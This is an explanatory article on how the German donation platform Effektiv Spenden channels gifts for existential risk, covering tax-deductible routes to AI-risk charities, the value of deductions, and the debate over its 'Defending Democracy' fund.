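Effektiv Spenden has collected money for existential risk since 2021, but it is unclear which organisations have received how much, whether the platform runs a pooled fund for the cause, or who would advise on the grants. In the best-documented option, two organisations that work on risks from AI direct large German and Swiss gifts through the platform.

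Effektiv Spenden probably added existential risk as a cause between November 2020, when none of its nine charities worked mainly on it, and October 2021. By then it had a category called "Technology risks and the long-term future". In its appeal for funds late that year, Effektiv Spenden reported that this category had received €49,530, less than 0.7% of the more than €7.5 million the organisation had raised since its launch. The effective altruism community had received €123,797, two and a half times as much.

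The 3% share for 2021 combines these two categories, so existential risk alone may have received much less. If donors kept dividing their money as before, existential risk received a little under 1% of the year's total, or about €160,000. But the platform raised more than three-quarters of its 2021 donations in November and December, and one large gift in those months could have changed the proportions.

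Donors can also support the effective altruism movement. According to Becker, the platform's director of technology, a separate form on the site has a section where German donors can make tax-deductible gifts to Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an international organisation that supports the movement. Schwiecker explained that Effektiv Spenden also kept handling donations for effektiveraltruismus.de after giving up that site, because the German association lacked the legal and technical means to handle them. Such gifts may lead more people to work on existential risk, but they primarily fund community building.

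### Where the option came from

The option probably comes from the donation service that Effektiv Spenden took over from the Effective Altruism Foundation. The foundation had regranted money to many more charities than the nine on Effektiv Spenden's site, and its own priority was the long-term future. The new category also appeared within months of the German handover. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits this explanation better than the idea that Effektiv Spenden changed its mind about what appeals to the public.

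The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF’s donation regranting service* (2020, updated November 2021) describes how the service began in Switzerland in 2014 and expanded to Germany and the Netherlands. The service was free for donors, and by late 2021 it had processed more than 28,000 donations from over 6,000 people, worth more than €19 million, for almost 50 organisations. Effektiv Spenden raised nearly as much in 2021 alone.

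The two organisations came into contact in 2018 and decided in mid-2019 that only one of them should run such a service. The foundation stopped accepting gifts for other charities from German donors at the end of 2020 and from Swiss donors at the end of 2021. Effektiv Spenden began managing all tax-deductible Swiss gifts on 29 November 2021, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Switzerland For Swiss taxpayers only*.

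Existing donors had to set up their monthly gifts again. The foundation cancelled the old ones where it could, but donors who paid by standing order had to cancel those themselves. Any gift that arrived after the deadline, even one meant for malaria nets, went to the foundation's main project, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case risks from advanced AI.

The handover also left Effektiv Spenden with a personal connection to the movement's grant-making funds. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of the foundation, was by then head of EA Funds and advised Effektiv Spenden on strategy as an associate. This does not show that the platform passed money to any of those funds.

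### Large gifts to particular organisations

Donors in Germany or Switzerland who give the Center on Long-Term Risk more than €20,000 can do so through Effektiv Spenden and deduct the gift from tax, according to the center's *Donate* page. Those who give less can use Giving What We Can, but it offers tax relief only to donors in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. Small donors in Germany and Switzerland could once get a deduction through the center's ordinary donation form, with the Effective Altruism Foundation as intermediary and Effektiv Spenden's Swiss association collecting bank transfers in francs.

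The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, has a similar arrangement. MIRI's *Tax-Advantaged Donations* gives the threshold as €20,000 for donors in Germany and Czechia and 20,000 francs for donors in Switzerland. Donors have to email Effektiv Spenden to arrange the gift. Neither organisation explains the threshold. The most likely reason is that handling each gift to a foreign organisation individually takes staff time that a small gift would not justify.

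In these cases the donor has chosen the organisation before approaching Effektiv Spenden, so the arrangements are not evidence that the platform considers either organisation especially cost-effective.

Donors elsewhere in the European Union may be able to use the same route. The European Court of Justice's 2009 Persche ruling opened the way for people to deduct gifts to charities in other member states. MIRI suggests that, in theory, a gift through Effektiv Spenden should therefore bring tax relief in any EU country that grants it for charitable donations. In practice, some donors in Denmark and France have reported success with cross-border gifts, while others, for instance in Austria, still report obstacles.

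Effektiv Spenden is not the only German organisation that regrants money abroad. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, sends its German donors to Stiftungen.org, according to its *Tax deductible donations*. A donor whose preferred charity is missing from Effektiv Spenden's site, or who wants to give less than €20,000, can ask the charity about other intermediaries before giving up the deduction.

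### What the deduction is worth

German taxpayers can deduct gifts of up to 20% of their annual income and carry any excess into the next year, according to Giving What We Can's *Tax deductibility of donations*. The deduction reduces taxable income, so its value depends on the donor's marginal tax rate, the rate on the last euro earned.

A donor with a marginal tax rate of 42% who gives €1,000 through Effektiv Spenden pays €420 less in tax, so the gift costs €580. If the donor instead gave €580 to an organisation that offers no deduction, that organisation would have to do 1,000/580, or about 1.72, times as much good with each euro to match the deductible gift. For a marginal rate *t*, this ratio is 1/(1 − *t*).

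| Marginal tax rate | Real cost of a €1,000 gift | How much better a non-deductible option must be |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | €750 | 1.33 times |
| 33.3% | €667 | 1.50 times |
| 42% | €580 | 1.72 times |

A German donor raised this problem in a forum thread, *Donating to EA Funds from Germany*, after finding that Effektiv Spenden did not offer the movement's grant-making funds. The finance lead at the Centre for Effective Altruism advised giving up the deduction if the fund was more than 50% better value than the deductible alternative. That threshold is correct for a marginal tax rate of one third but too low for a donor who pays 42%. After tax, giving €1,000 to the deductible charity costs this donor the same as giving €580 to the fund. If the fund were 60% better, the €580 would do only as much good as €928 given to the charity.

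The difference matters only when two options are close. Someone who believes that work on existential risk does ten times as much good as fighting poverty should give to it even without a deduction. The tax rules matter more when a donor is choosing between two existential risk organisations and may have no strong reason to think one is 1.72 times as good as the other.

The 20% limit makes the large-gift route less useful than it looks. A donor needs an income of at least €100,000 to deduct €20,000 in a single year. Someone who earns €60,000 could deduct €12,000 in the first year and would have to carry the remaining €8,000 forward. People who usually give €5,000 a year could save for just over four years to reach the threshold, but the charity would have to wait for the money, which is a serious drawback for donors who expect the most dangerous developments in AI within those four years.

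### Funds that other organisations run

In 2022 Effektiv Spenden found almost no public evaluations of work on existential risk. A donor can still leave the choice to a specialist fund's managers, but EA Funds has closed its Long-Term Future Fund and started a Transformative AI Fund in its place (*The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). The new fund has a similar remit but a different team, and Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it (*Transformative AI Fund*). Donors who trusted the old fund's managers therefore have to judge the new team.

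The Centre for Effective Altruism hosts the new fund, according to its *Transformative AI Fund*. Germans have been able to make tax-deductible gifts to the centre through Effektiv Spenden, but it is unclear whether they can reserve a gift for the fund.

Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also open to the public. Longview reported that 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025, from which the fund made six grants. The average was about $690 per donor, far below the minimum gift that Effektiv Spenden will pass on to the Center on Long-Term Risk or MIRI. There is no known connection between Longview's fund and Effektiv Spenden.

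### How the platform handled democracy

Effektiv Spenden's treatment of democracy, another cause with little evaluation behind it, is much better documented. On 10 January 2024 CORRECTIV reported on a secret meeting of the far right in Germany, and more than two million people joined the demonstrations that followed. Four weeks later the platform opened its "Defending Democracy" fund. In *Introducing the Effektiv Spenden "Defending Democracy" fund*, Sebastian Schienle (2024), the platform's co-founder and director of research, wrote that he hoped to help people already giving to the cause choose better, to persuade those who had held back for lack of research, and to introduce more Germans to effective giving.

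In the announcement, Effektiv Spenden called the recommendations and grants "speculative". It also saw a low risk that a less well-researched cause would dilute the idea of effective giving, and a medium risk that donors would move money from better-researched charities. To limit the second risk, it used its newsletter to recommend the fund only for additional donations. It promised to monitor the effect and to close the fund if necessary.

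It kept the first promise. By 30 April 2024 the fund had raised about €287,000, of which the platform thought around €21,000 would otherwise have gone to its other causes. Schienle described this as just under 1% of what the platform had raised for all its other grantees through new donations. The €21,000 was also about 7% of the fund's income, which better shows how much of the money was new to the platform. A reader asked how he had calculated the figure, but got no answer in the discussion.

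In less than three months, the fund raised almost six times what "Technology risks and the long-term future" had received by October 2021. Effektiv Spenden was much larger by 2024, and few causes benefit from demonstrations on that scale. Even so, the difference suggests that weak evidence does not deter donors when a cause is in the news.

#### The new evaluator

Effektiv Spenden also helped to start the evaluator Power for Democracies. Markus Beeko, a former head of Amnesty International in Germany, founded the evaluator in 2023 with Stefan Shaw and Stephan Schwahlen. Shaw and Schwahlen had also co-founded Effektiv Spenden and founded its partner legacies.now.

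One commenter saw a serious conflict of interest in this, because donors rely on Effektiv Spenden to recommend projects that independent researchers have checked, but it was promoting a cause through its own spin-off. The commenter objected that only a small "Beta" label set the fund apart, and wanted it listed separately on the site with a prominent disclaimer. The announcement disclosed that Effektiv Spenden had helped to launch the evaluator, but the explanation on the donation form covered only the weaker research and the focus on Germany. Effektiv Spenden's staff answered many other criticisms in the discussion, but not this one.

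#### The focus on Germany

Schwiecker conceded that money would probably do more elsewhere, and another commenter estimated that a donation would do 20 times as much good in the United States. The commenter put the chance of a US president who was not committed to democracy at 50%, and the chance of a party that was not committed to it joining the next German government at no more than 0.5%, which makes the American danger 100 times as likely. The commenter multiplied this by four for the larger US population, then divided by two because a gift there was less likely to add to total funding, and by ten because other donors had already paid for the easiest work.

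Almost all of that result comes from the first factor, which measures how likely the danger is, not how much a donation would reduce it. A country's democracy can be in great danger even when foreign donors can do little to help. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the United States would still rank ahead.

Schienle replied that many of the platform's donors wanted to defend democracy in Germany and were not looking for the greatest global effect. He hoped the fund would introduce them to effective giving, so that the platform could later guide them to better options abroad and to other causes. A critic called this "bait and switch" advertising and argued that donors should be able to trust a recommendation for its own sake. Becker objected that the platform had described the German focus as temporary on its website, and had said in its newsletter that it did not expect "truly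 robust donation recommendations before 2025". This answers the charge of misleading donors well, but the critic objected mainly to the motive, and choosing a subject for its popularity does restrict what the research can find.

Schwiecker defended the experiment by writing that effective giving organisations had seen "basically zero or even negative growth" for two years and that he was open to new ways of reaching many more people. He accepted that the fund might harm the platform's reputation among supporters of the far-right AfD, then at about 19% in the polls, but thought few of them would ever have become donors.

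Effektiv Spenden ended the beta phase on 30 July 2025 and opened the fund to projects worldwide. Power for Democracies has since published its first recommendations, which focus on Turkey, Argentina and the United States. The commenter who made the estimate had suggested two of those three countries in early 2024.

#### The limits of charity law

The critic of the fund's marketing also asked what would happen if the most effective way to defend democracy were a gift to a political party, or to another group without full tax privileges. Recommending such a gift might endanger Effektiv Spenden's own charitable status, but leaving it out would mean withholding the best advice. Schwiecker answered that the platform's rule is to recommend only tax-exempt options.

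The same rule applies to existential risk. If electing particular politicians were the cheapest way to get better laws on AI or pandemics, Effektiv Spenden could not recommend it, and donors who wanted to fund it would have to give elsewhere.
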